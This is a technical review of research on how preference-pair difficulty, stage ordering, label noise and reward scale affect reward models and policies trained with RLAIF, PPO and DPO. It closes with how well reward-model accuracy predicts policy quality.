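Lin and colleagues used three base models (Gemma-1-2B, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B) and three tasks (harmlessness, helpfulness and summarization). Every method used the same number of pairs and the same PPO settings. They then used GPT-4o to compare each trained policy's responses with those of the starting policy on 1,000 samples, and the experiment covered five runs.

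There were three main baselines. One used random pairs labelled according to written principles, as in *Constitutional AI*. Conventional RLAIF also used random pairs, but its judge wrote out a comparison before choosing. The RLCD baseline used only contrastive pairs. The 2025 version of the paper gives these win rates for the two smaller models:

| Training pairs | Gemma: harmless | Gemma: helpful | Gemma: summary | LLaMA: harmless | LLaMA: helpful | LLaMA: summary |
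|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, *Constitutional AI* labels | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Contrastive only (RLCD) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Random, conventional RLAIF labels | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Curriculum-RLAIF | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

(The 2026 revision puts conventional RLAIF at 0.88 on LLaMA harmlessness.)

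The curriculum did best in every column, with an average win rate of 0.92 against 0.85 for conventional RLAIF. Contrastive-only and conventional training sets sit at opposite ends of the difficulty range, yet their average win rates were 0.84 and 0.85, so difficulty alone would have given almost no basis for predicting which policy would be better. Cleaner labels may have helped the easy set about as much as closer comparisons helped the hard one, but these results can't separate the two effects.

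The labelling method mattered even when the pairs were random. The two baselines that use random pairs differ mainly in how the judge labels them, and they averaged 0.81 and 0.85. This 0.04 gain from better labelling was more than half as large as the further gain from conventional RLAIF to the curriculum.

### The order of the stages

Lin and colleagues next kept the curriculum's pairs and changed only the order of the four stages. Each cell below gives the win rates for harmlessness, helpfulness and summarization.

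| Order of stages | Gemma-1-2B | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 0.92 / 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.93 / 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.97 / 0.95 |
| Shuffled | 0.85 / 0.85 / 0.82 | 0.86 / 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.91 / 0.88 |
| Hard to easy | 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.89 / 0.91 / 0.87 |

All three orders use the same pairs with the same labels, so composition alone cannot explain their different results. On average, easy-to-hard training beat shuffled stages by 7 percentage points and hard-to-easy training by 10. Order made a larger difference than the choice between Curriculum-RLAIF and conventional RLAIF.

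Over the two smaller models, the graded mix with shuffled stages averaged 0.85, the same as conventional RLAIF, which uses random pairs alone. In reverse order the mix did clearly worse, averaging 0.80. Replacing three quarters of the hard pairs with easier ones, most of which probably had more accurate labels, brought no benefit unless the stages also ran from easy to hard.

Lin and colleagues report no spread across runs for the order ablation, so it is hard to tell how much the win rates would change if they retrained the models. Sampling error in the evaluation is easier to estimate. With 1,000 independent comparisons for each policy, the difference between 0.92 and 0.85 is about five standard errors, while the difference between 0.85 and 0.82 is less than two. This calculation leaves out any variation from changing the random seed for the reward model or for PPO.

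The consistency of the results partly makes up for the missing spread. Easy-to-hard training came first in all nine combinations of model and task. If order had no effect and the nine results were independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 20,000. They aren't fully independent, because they share a design and perhaps a single shuffled order. Still, ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain the advantage of easy-to-hard training. The difference between shuffled and hard-to-easy stages is less certain, especially for Qwen2.5-32B, where it never exceeded one point.

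It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from starting with easy pairs or from finishing with random ones. Random pairs may be the most useful to finish on, because later training can overwrite what a model learned earlier and these pairs are the most similar to the policy's unsteered outputs at the start of reinforcement learning. Hard-to-easy training finishes on contrastive pairs, which are the least similar to those outputs.

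A simple way to test whether the gradual increase in difficulty matters much is to reverse the first three stages and keep the random pairs last. If the win rate stayed near 0.92, the final stage would explain most of the effect.

### Curricula without bridging pairs or AI labels

In the linear-mixing variant of the curriculum, Lin and colleagues use only contrastive and random pairs, raising the share of random pairs from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. Averaged across the two smaller models, its win rate was 0.87, 2 points above conventional RLAIF and 5 points below the full curriculum.

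Bridging pairs therefore seem to help. But with phases of equal size, half of the pairs in the linear-mixing curriculum have AI labels, compared with a quarter in the full curriculum. That difference could account for some of the 5 points.

The anchored curriculum does without the judge. The model first writes a plain response, called the anchor, and then an improved version and a degraded version of it. This produces a ranking of three responses,

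$$y^{a+}\succ y^{a}\succ y^{a-}$$

where $y^a$ is the anchor. Pairs drawn from the three responses can then form stages of increasing difficulty. The average win rate was 0.89, second only to the full curriculum among the five designs. Lin and colleagues suggest that it fell short because the three responses depend on one another and so vary less.

A curriculum with no AI labels thus outperformed conventional RLAIF, which labels every pair. This is some evidence against the idea that the reward model mainly needs labelled pairs of plain samples that are close in quality. Carefully comparing an answer with an edited version of itself may teach similar distinctions with less noise.

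### Sorting pairs by measured difficulty

If difficulty is what matters, measuring it for each pair should work at least as well as inferring it from the instructions. Lin and colleagues tried two ways of measuring it, again with training sets in which only a quarter of the pairs had AI labels. One method sorted the pairs by their reward distance under the model being trained, and the other by their reward distance under an external 70-billion-parameter reward model.

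Sorting pairs with the model in training averaged 0.92 across the two smaller models, the same as the standard curriculum. It did better on summaries and slightly worse on most of the other tasks. Sorting with the external scorer averaged 0.90. The model in training produced narrow stages with little overlap, unlike the broad stages of the standard curriculum, but this sharper sorting brought no overall gain. Lin and colleagues suggest that some variety within each stage may even help the reward model generalize.

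Sorting by difficulty was less successful when all the pairs were random. On LLaMA-3-8B harmlessness, random pairs ordered by the external model's reward distance gave a win rate of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for unordered random pairs. The difference is only about two standard errors of evaluation noise, so it may not show that sorting does harm, but it does not support a general rule that easy-to-hard training improves the policy.

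The failure has at least two plausible causes. One is that sorted random pairs end with only the closest calls, where the judge's labels are least reliable, while the standard curriculum ends with a cross-section of random pairs, some of them fairly easy. Another is that sorting by absolute reward distance can put clearly mislabelled pairs in the first, supposedly easy stage.

These explanations suggest different remedies. If the cause is noise at the end of training, developers could finish on pairs with a mixture of distances or leave out the closest pairs. If the cause is wrong labels at the beginning, sorting pairs by the signed gap would remove many of those labels from the first stage.

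### Difficulty and label noise

Curriculum-RLAIF differs from conventional RLAIF in label noise as well as difficulty. Suppose the judge mislabels 25% of random pairs, and labels taken from the instructions are wrong for 8% of the others. Conventional RLAIF would train on 25% wrong labels and the curriculum on about 12%. The lower noise could explain any improvement, even if difficulty had no effect.

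The order ablation partly answers this objection. Shuffled and ordered stages contain the same number of wrong labels, so lower overall noise cannot explain the difference between them. Lower noise is also not sufficient on its own, because the shuffled stages did no better than conventional RLAIF. However, changing the order also changes when the reward model trains on the wrong labels. Easy-to-hard training leaves the judge's labels until last, when earlier training may have made the model less sensitive to the wrong ones.

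Lin and colleagues could hold the label source constant by having the same judge relabel all the contrastive and bridging pairs. An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that relabelling might make little difference with a strong judge, since the two kinds of label performed similarly at 30 billion parameters, and Lin and colleagues use a newer 70-billion-parameter judge. But the earlier result varied by task and covered only contrastive pairs, so the effect of relabelling here still needs to be tested.

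Another control would keep all the pairs and their order but flip some labels in the easier stages until every stage had the same error rate. If easy-to-hard ordering still had an advantage, the timing of label errors could not explain it.

### Shuffling individual pairs

None of the baselines shuffles the individual pairs of the full curriculum. The shuffled condition changes only the order of the stages, so the reward model still trains on a long run of one kind of pair followed by a long run of another. Conventional RLAIF has no stages, but it uses only random pairs. Linear mixing combines two kinds of pair within each phase, but it leaves out bridging pairs and still moves from easy to hard.

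The lack of a comparison with fully shuffled pairs is a serious gap, because most developers would shuffle individual pairs by default. If a full shuffle also reached 0.92, that would mean blocks in the wrong order do harm and a curriculum offers no advantage over ordinary training. If it stayed near 0.85, the case for the curriculum would be much stronger.

Research on language-model pretraining offers some guidance. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) examined three curricula in which the model performed best partway through and then got worse on the hardest texts. For each curriculum, it trained a new model on all the text used before the best point, fully shuffled.

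The new models did better than a random baseline using the full dataset, which suggests that leaving out the hardest texts helped. The models trained in order did even better, but the comparison stops those runs where they scored best, which probably gives them some advantage.

Pang and colleagues compared DPO training on the same preference pairs in random and easy-to-hard order. With LLaMA-3-8B, easy-to-hard order gave better results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge compares responses to general instructions. This comparison is closer to the missing control, though it involves no reward model or reinforcement learning.

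The complete method, MixDPO, also changes the training objective for the hardest pairs so that the policy learns to imitate the preferred response. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate rose from 9.4% under ordinary DPO to 14.4%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more demanding prompts, the win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. These mixed results don't isolate the effect of ordering, but they are a reason to test any curriculum on more than one benchmark.

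### The learning-rate schedule

The effect of order may also depend on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. The rate falls gradually towards zero in many training runs, so the last examples have less influence than they would at a constant rate.

*Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) tests order effects in supervised fine-tuning at the 7-billion-parameter scale, using one set of conflicting examples in ten arrangements. Results differed about five times as much between arrangements with a constant learning rate as with cosine decay. A reported order effect is therefore hard to interpret or reproduce without knowing the learning-rate schedule. For a staged curriculum, it also matters whether the rate decays once over the whole run or restarts at each stage.

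The same paper finds that order affected which of the conflicting conventions the model followed. When a score accepted any of the conventions, the effect of order was exactly zero. Something similar could happen in Curriculum-RLAIF if the steering instructions and the AI judge apply slightly different standards. Easy-to-hard training ends with the judge's labels, so the reward model may fit the judge's standard more closely. If GPT-4o shares that standard, the policy will get a higher win rate even if the reward model is no better at telling good responses from bad ones in general.

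Repeating the order ablation with constant and falling learning rates would show how much of the effect depends on the last pairs in training. Evaluating the policies by both GPT-4o's standard and the one used in the steering instructions would show whether the order had only changed which standard the reward model followed.

### The scale of the rewards

Using the same PPO settings for every method may not compare reward models fairly, because how strongly a given KL penalty restrains the policy depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Doubling every score leaves the ranking of responses unchanged but has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving the penalty coefficient $\beta$. Lin and colleagues took their settings from Yang and colleagues, who chose the KL penalty and the number of PPO steps by trying several values.

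Pairs labelled by their instructions may well produce rewards on a larger scale, because their labels are always certain. In experiments by Yang and colleagues with LLaMA-7B, the reward model trained on contrastive pairs agreed with human helpfulness labels 64% of the time and gave the human-preferred response an average probability of 0.60. The figures for the model trained on AI-labelled pairs were 61% and 0.51. The contrastive model was only slightly more accurate but much more decisive, so a policy trained against it with the same penalty could move further from its starting point.

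The order of the stages could also affect the scale of the reward scores, since the final stage may stretch or shrink them. Some PPO implementations standardize rewards, which would reduce the problem. A more direct check is to compare policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy. If the easy-to-hard policy were still better, a difference in reward scale would no longer explain its advantage.

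### Win rates near the ceiling

Many of the win rates are so high that equal differences between them aren't comparable. GPT-4o must choose one of the two responses even if neither is acceptable, so the win rate measures how often it chooses the trained policy's response, not how much better that response is. A policy that slightly improved every response could reach 100%.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough way to compare high win rates. If two policies beat the same starting policy with win rates $w_1$ and $w_2$, the formula predicts that the first will beat the second with probability

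$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{w_1}{1-w_1}-\log\frac{w_2}{1-w_2}\right)$$

For LLaMA-3-8B harmlessness, the ordered and shuffled curricula had win rates of 0.93 and 0.86, which implies that the ordered policy would win 68% of direct comparisons. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rates were 0.96 and 0.90, which is a smaller gap but implies that the ordered policy would win 73%. Order may therefore matter more for the larger model than the raw win rates suggest.

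Rounding makes these estimates imprecise, because a reported 0.96 could mean odds anywhere from 21:1 to 28:1. Comparing the trained policies directly with each other would avoid this problem and give a more sensitive test. With 1,000 samples per policy, the difference between 0.93 and 0.86 is about 5 standard errors. A direct win rate of 68% on 1,000 samples would be about 12 standard errors from an even split.

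## Whether to train on easier or harder pairs

Developers who have more preference pairs than they need, or who suspect that some pairs harm training, must decide which to use. Published results conflict on whether pairs with a large or a small gap between the responses work better.

Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, tried to resolve the conflict by separating difficulty from other properties of the data. They measured difficulty by the gap in reward between the two responses and assumed access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the truth. They then compared easier and harder pairs in reward-model training, DPO, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that draws several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

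Easier pairs consistently did better, especially with smaller base models, and the advantage remained when the reward estimates were noisy. The easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat the full dataset with a fifth as much training. This is good evidence that difficulty matters in its own right. But an advantage in each kind of training does not show that a reward model trained on easy pairs leads to a better policy. Showing that requires training the reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it.

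| Study | Trained a reward model | Ran reinforcement learning | Used DPO | Pairs that did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wibisono and colleagues | Yes | Yes (GRPO) | Yes | Easier |
| Lin, Lu and colleagues | Yes | Yes (PPO, with that reward model) | Yes, separately | Easier |
| Gao and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Easier |
| Qi and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, separately | Harder |
| Pang and colleagues | No | No | Yes, on the easier pairs | Both, with different losses |
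| Huang and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Clear to a reward model, unclear to the policy |

DPO has no separate reward model, so the studies that used only DPO bear on the claim indirectly.

### The case for large, consistent distances

Lin, Lu and colleagues begin with the fact that most preference datasets contain only one label per pair. Suppose annotators would choose response $y_1$ with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least 0.5, and let $z$ be the reward model's score for $y_1$ minus its score for $y_2$. If every pair had unlimited labels, the loss for the pair would be

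$$\ell_{\text{expected}}=-p\log\sigma(z)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-z)$$

With a single label in favour of $y_1$, the loss is only $-\log\sigma(z)$. Subtracting one from the other, and using the fact that $\log\frac{\sigma(z)}{\sigma(-z)}=z$, gives

$$\ell_{\text{label}}-\ell_{\text{expected}}=-(1-p)\,z$$

The mean squared error over the dataset is therefore $\mathbb{E}[(1-p)^2z^2]$. Lin, Lu and colleagues split this average into two factors:

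$$\mathrm{MSE}=\Big[\mathrm{Var}(p)+\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^2\Big]\cdot\mathbb{E}[z^2]$$

The factor in square brackets is small when $p$ is high on average and varies little between pairs. They conclude that reward models learn best from pairs whose distances are large and consistent.

The split is a weak step because it requires $(1-p)^2$ and $z^2$ to be uncorrelated, but Lin, Lu and colleagues estimate $p$ as $\sigma(z)$, so $p$ and $z$ determine each other. Without the split, the squared error for a pair is $(z\,\sigma(-z))^2$. This is 0.008 for a gap of 0.2, rises to 0.078 for a gap of about 1.28, and falls to 0.020 for a gap of 3. By this measure a near-tie is less of a problem than a fairly clear preference, but the argument requires it to be more of one.

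A better argument from the same setup is that single labels exaggerate close preferences far more than clear ones. A single label pushes the two scores apart with strength $1-\sigma(z)$, while the expected loss would push with strength $p-\sigma(z)$. The excess is $1-p$, which is 0.45 when 55% of annotators would agree with the label and 0.05 when 95% would. This is a reason to distrust small distances, but it leaves open how much the reward model could learn from them.

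### The PPO experiment

To test the idea, Lin, Lu and colleagues trained reward models on about 120,000 human-labelled pairs from HH-RLHF and set aside another 40,000 for PPO. They trained an initial reward model on all the training pairs, ranked them by its reward distance, and made subsets of the pairs with the largest distances, keeping between 40% and 90% of the total. They then trained a new reward model on each subset and ran PPO against it. They used random subsets of the same sizes as controls. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with the dataset's preferred responses on 512 prompts. The win rates below are the highest for each kind of subset across all sizes, with the share of pairs kept in brackets.

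| Base model | Before PPO | All pairs | Random subset | Large-distance subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 44.1% | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 53.1% | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral-7B | 47.1% | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

Choosing the best of several subset sizes gives the subsets an advantage over the single run on all pairs. On Mistral-7B, a random subset beat the full dataset by 4.5 points, which roughly indicates how much this choice and ordinary variation can add. Comparing large-distance subsets with random ones is fairer because both had the same advantage. The large-distance subsets scored 6 to 9 points higher, a difference of between two and four standard errors of sampling noise.

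Win rates tended to fall when Lin, Lu and colleagues filtered the data to less than 50% to 60% of the pairs, perhaps because the reward model had learned too simple a preference. Keeping only the pairs with the smallest distances was much worse and produced reward models with less than 50% accuracy.

The experiment also bears on whether difficulty helps predict policy alignment beyond what reward-model accuracy predicts. The reward models trained on large-distance and random subsets were about equally accurate on held-out pairs, yet they led to quite different policies. Filtering did raise the average probability that the reward models gave to the preferred response. With accuracy unchanged, this means the score gaps had grown. As in Curriculum-RLAIF, part of the improvement may therefore come from the larger scale of the rewards. *RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) raised win rates in DPO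 by adding a loss term that encourages larger margins, so wider gaps may help even without a change in the data.

### Removing the hardest pairs from DPO

Gao and colleagues also favour easier pairs, measuring difficulty by validation loss. They ran DPO on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with two datasets and three random seeds. Including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. Training on only the easier pairs worked about as well in shuffled order as in easy-to-hard order, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs. In Curriculum-RLAIF, by contrast, the order of the stages made a large difference.

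Two other explanations for the harm done by hard pairs failed. One was that the hard pairs came last and made the model forget what it had learned, but mixing random pairs into every batch, which should have reduced the forgetting, did not help. The other was that the learning rate was unsuitable, but raising or lowering it did not help either.

Gao and colleagues then built Selective DPO, which trains on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback. Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1% with ordinary DPO to 27.1% with Selective DPO, and LLaMA-3-8B's rose from 18.2% to 24.9%.

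Pang and colleagues had less success with the method. When they ran it on LLaMA-3-8B with a newer judge, the length-corrected win rate was 8.9%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO. The uncorrected rate rose from 16.8% to 30.4%, which suggests that much of the gain came from longer answers. Gao and colleagues note that their method tends to favour longer responses. On the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-3-8B, Pang and colleagues report 3.3% for Selective DPO and 19.5% for ordinary DPO. Such a large drop may reflect badly chosen training settings rather than the choice of pairs, but it makes the original gains look less dependable.

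### Selecting the smallest implicit gaps

Qi and colleagues recommend the opposite, keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest signed implicit reward gap, because such pairs change the model more during training. They trained reward models from Gemma-2-2B on four datasets and measured their accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training pairs | SHP | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
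| Hardest 10% | 70.6% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 75.2% |
| Random 10% | 68.8% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| Selective DPO's choice, 10% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 71.9% | 75.2% |
| All pairs | 70.1% | 78.1% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

The hardest pairs beat random pairs on every dataset, though the full dataset still did better on three of the four. Qi and colleagues also trained policies with DPO, and the hardest pairs beat random ones by about 1 percentage point on average in length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The benchmark has only 805 prompts, so a difference of that size on any one dataset is within sampling noise. They did not run reinforcement learning with their reward models.

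Qi and colleagues did not train on the easiest 10% by the same measure, which weakens this evidence for hard pairs. The closest comparison is their version of Selective DPO, which they describe as choosing pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty. This method also beat random selection on all four datasets in reward-model training. Pairs from either end of the range may be more useful than a random sample.

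Response length also explains part of the result, because it distorts the implicit reward. The selected responses were longer than average. On Skywork, choosing the longest 10% of pairs gave 73.0% accuracy, about 1 point above random selection. Correcting the reward gap for length reduced the hardest pairs' advantage over random ones from 4.0 points to 2.3.

On SHP, a dataset of human preferences, training on the hardest 5% of pairs gave an accuracy of only 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for the hardest 10%. Too little data is unlikely to be the cause, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and training on the hardest 10% of UltraFeedback worked well with only about 6,000. Wrong labels are a more likely cause, because ranking pairs by a signed gap puts many mislabelled ones among the hardest.

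### Changing the loss for small-margin pairs

Pang and colleagues suggest that hard pairs are useful but that DPO is the wrong way to train on them. When they divided UltraFeedback into three difficulty levels by rating gap and trained LLaMA-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each, harder pairs produced worse policies.

They attribute this to likelihood displacement. DPO is supposed to raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one. When the two are very similar, it can lower both, which moves the policy away from the answer it was meant to learn. MixDPO therefore switches from DPO to imitation for the hard pairs. In their comparison of the method's components, this gave a better length-corrected win rate than discarding the hard pairs or continuing with DPO.

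The method is sensitive to how many pairs count as hard. Raising the threshold from a rating gap of 0.5 to 1.0 cut the length-corrected win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%. At 1.5, the win rate was 3.8%, well below that of ordinary DPO.

Imitation uses only the preferred response. MixDPO therefore shows that hard pairs often contain a good answer, which could be true even if the labels were random. A discriminative reward model learns only from the comparison between the two responses, so it cannot benefit from a good answer in the same way.

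### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Task difficulty and pair difficulty are separate variables, though research on the first can look like evidence about the second. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on competition mathematics problems from the three easiest levels of a five-level dataset, then used them to judge solutions at every level. The models scored each step of a solution.

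With PPO, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier system trained on problems from all levels. Most of the improvement was on easy problems. On the hard ones, accuracy rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, about three more problems out of roughly 270. Results were more convincing when the reward model only weighted votes among many sampled solutions. Weighted voting beat a simple majority vote, by a wider margin on the harder problems.

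*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports a similar pattern for fine-tuning in general. On hard test questions, training on easy data closed 70% to 100% of the performance gap between no training and training on hard data. Easy data did better than hard data when hard examples were more expensive to collect or more often mislabelled.

These results show that a model can generalize from easy problems to harder ones, but not that a reward model trained on obvious differences in quality can detect subtle ones, since a hard problem can still produce a pair in which one response is obviously better. If reward models generalized just as well from obvious to subtle differences, developers would have much less need for close pairs. They could test this by training a reward model only on pairs with large quality gaps and evaluating it on pairs with small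 ones.

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, came closer to varying only the prompt. They measured a prompt's difficulty by the average reward of ten responses from the policy. They paired the best and worst of five responses, so even hard prompts would usually produce a visible gap between the two. After DPO on the hardest quarter of prompts, a Tulu 3 model had a length-corrected win rate of 24.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 29.5% after training on the same number of easier prompts. Ordering the prompts from easy to hard did not help, and neither did using a 70-billion-parameter model to supply better preferred responses.

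In reinforcement learning, hard tasks can be the better choice. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) used GRPO to train models on reasoning tasks and found the largest gains, up to 47%, from the hardest examples and the smallest from the easiest. This is because GRPO calculates the advantage by comparing each response's score with the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every response is correct. If GRPO draws eight answers per question, a model that succeeds 95% of the time produces a mixture of right and wrong answers in only 34% of groups, while a model that succeeds 30% of the time does so in 94%. At a success rate of 1%, the share falls to 8%.

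Hard prompts for reinforcement learning are therefore compatible with easy pairs for the reward model. A developer could reasonably use both.

### Can label noise explain the conflict?

Label noise would explain why hard pairs hurt in some datasets and help in others, and there is good evidence that it contributes. The smallest-distance pairs in HH-RLHF produced reward models that performed worse than chance, and the hardest 5% of SHP gave much worse results than the hardest 10%. Gao and colleagues also saw a larger drop from hard pairs in UltraFeedback, which has known labelling errors, than in a smaller, cleaner dataset.

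However, correcting the labels recovers only a little of the loss. Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest pairs and, separately, the labels that ArmoRM, a strong reward model, contradicted. The second change raised the length-corrected win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral-7B and 0.9 points for LLaMA-3-8B, whereas dropping the hardest half of the pairs raised it by 12.0 and 6.7 points. Easier pairs also did better in the oracle experiments by Wibisono and colleagues, where wrong labels should matter less.

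Relabelling doesn't help when two responses are equally good, though, because neither label is right and flipping it replaces one arbitrary choice with another. The failure of label correction is therefore evidence that the data does not contain many plain mistakes, but it could still contain many near-ties.

### Can model capacity explain it?

A larger model may be able to learn distinctions that a smaller one cannot. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models on increasing shares of a dataset, starting with the easiest pairs, and the best share was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Wibisono and colleagues also found that easy pairs had the largest advantage in small models. Xiao and colleagues saw the same tendency with prompts. The more capable Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did about equally well on hard and easier ones.

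If the best share kept rising at the same rate with each doubling in model size, it would reach 100% at around 80 billion parameters. That is a long extrapolation from three small models, but it is a reason to be careful about applying this research to the much larger models that leading developers train. Difficulty might matter less for those models, or the harmful pairs might be fewer and closer.

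The reward model of Qi and colleagues did better with hard pairs than with random ones. Capacity does not explain this result, because a model with only 2 billion parameters should have struggled with hard pairs.

### Can the data budget explain it?

The published results do not fit the idea that developers with little data need clear examples, while those with plenty can drop the obvious ones and concentrate on pairs that are hard to judge. The hardest pairs beat random pairs when Qi and colleagues kept only 10% of the data, and the easiest pairs did well when Wibisono and colleagues kept 20%.

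The experiments by Pang and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues are similar enough to compare closely. Both ran DPO on UltraFeedback with 8-billion-parameter Llama models, using about 5,000 and 6,000 pairs respectively. One found that harder pairs were worse than easier ones, but the other found that the hardest pairs were slightly better than random ones. The difference could be due to the measure of difficulty, the comparison group or chance, since neither the amount of data nor the training algorithm can explain it.

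### Can the measure of difficulty explain it?

Huang and colleagues noticed that some methods select pairs with a large gap according to a reward model, while others select pairs with a small gap according to the policy's implicit reward. These rules can be compatible, because a difference may be clear to the reward model but not yet learned by the policy. Their measure, alignment potential, combines the two:

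$$M_{AP}=|\Delta r|-|\Delta r_{\mathrm{DPO}}|$$

where $\Delta r$ is the gap between an external reward model's scores and $\Delta r_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is the gap between the policy's implicit rewards. Training on the 40% of pairs with the highest $M_{AP}$ beat selection by either gap alone, for both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it.

The absolute values guard against errors by the reward model. In one pair, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the policy's implicit reward favoured the right answer by 5.5. A signed version of the measure would give this pair 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and so rank it as excellent training data. With absolute values, the pair gets 0.7, which is below average. The measure also depends on the DPO coefficient $\beta$, which scales the implicit gap, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the reward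 model when $\beta$ is very small and on the policy when it is very large.

Alignment potential can reconcile a preference for large explicit gaps with a preference for small implicit ones, but it cannot resolve the conflict between Gao and colleagues' method and Qi and colleagues' method. Ranking pairs by validation loss amounts to ranking them by the signed implicit gap, and one method discards the pairs that the other keeps. The two methods calculate the gap with different models, but Qi and colleagues got similar accuracy with three pairs of scoring models, between 74.9% and 75.9% on Skywork.

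The gap in quality between two responses also doesn't measure how good they are. Lee, Kim and colleagues selected the third of their pairs in which the responses were of high quality and varied little. On three benchmarks, the resulting policies matched or beat those trained on the full dataset. These pairs are hard if judged by the gap alone, but so are pairs of equally bad responses, which may be of little use for training. Datasets with different proportions of these two kinds of pair could easily give opposite results for hard pairs. Any test of difficulty should therefore record the average quality of the responses as well as the gap between them.

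### Can the training algorithm explain it?

The training algorithm affects how much harm hard pairs do. Likelihood displacement is a problem for DPO, which changes the probabilities of the two responses directly. A discriminative reward model only scores them, so it should not have this problem, and the amount of harm hard pairs do in DPO experiments is a poor guide to how much they do in RLAIF.

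But the algorithm does not seem to determine which kind of pair is better, because studies disagree even when they use the same one. Lin, Lu and colleagues found an advantage for large distances in both DPO and PPO. Their best win rate with large distances in DPO was 73.6%, compared with 62.2% for random subsets and 66.8% for all the pairs. Wibisono and colleagues favoured easier pairs in all three kinds of training, and Qi and colleagues favoured harder ones in both DPO and reward-model training.

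The PPO experiment is the most relevant evidence for a developer choosing among existing pairs, and it supports removing the closest pairs while keeping at least half of the data. But its labels came from people, and an AI judge makes different mistakes. People who are unsure often disagree with one another, so many of their errors cancel out over a large dataset. An AI judge may instead repeat the same questionable verdict, as GPT-4 often did on close pairs from HH-RLHF. A reward model could learn such a consistent preference easily, and more close pairs labeled by the same judge would reinforce it.

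## What reward-model accuracy says about the trained policy

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, which they can calculate without training a policy. But when Lin, Lu and colleagues trained reward models on large-distance and random subsets of the same data, the models had similar accuracy and led to quite different policies. Pair difficulty can improve on accuracy as a predictor only where accuracy doesn't explain such differences. How much accuracy leaves unexplained depends on the test pairs and on how the developer uses the reward model.

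### How closely accuracy tracks the policy

A direct test needs many reward models and a trusted way to score the resulting policies. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same roughly 105,000 preference pairs, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. They optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each reward model, once with PPO and once with best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. They then used each reward model in turn as the gold reward, the standard for judging the policies optimized against the other nine.

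Their measure of success is the normalised drop ratio:

$$\mathrm{NDR}=\frac{G_{\text{proxy}}-G_{\text{start}}}{G_{\text{gold}}-G_{\text{start}}}$$

Each $G$ is the average gold reward of one policy's responses. $G_{\text{start}}$ is for the starting policy, $G_{\text{proxy}}$ is for the policy optimized against the imperfect reward model, and $G_{\text{gold}}$ is for the policy optimized against the gold reward with the same settings. If these averages are 1, 2.2 and 3 points, the ratio is 0.6, which means that training against the imperfect reward model achieved 60% of the gain from training against the gold reward. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better, and a negative one means training made the policy worse.

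Accuracy on RewardBench predicted this ratio moderately well. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. The Kendall correlations were 0.66 and 0.47. Assuming no ties, this means the more accurate of two reward models led to the better policy about 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% with PPO, compared with 50% by chance.

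The PPO correlation of 0.61 is not very stable. It comes from the main experiment, which used no KL penalty. An appendix that varies the penalty with the same reward models gives a Spearman correlation of only 0.48 with no penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, and 0.63 with a penalty of 0.1. The correlation may be higher with a penalty because the policy stays closer to its starting point. But since two results for what should be the same condition differ by 0.13, differences of about 0.1 between PPO correlations could easily be noise.

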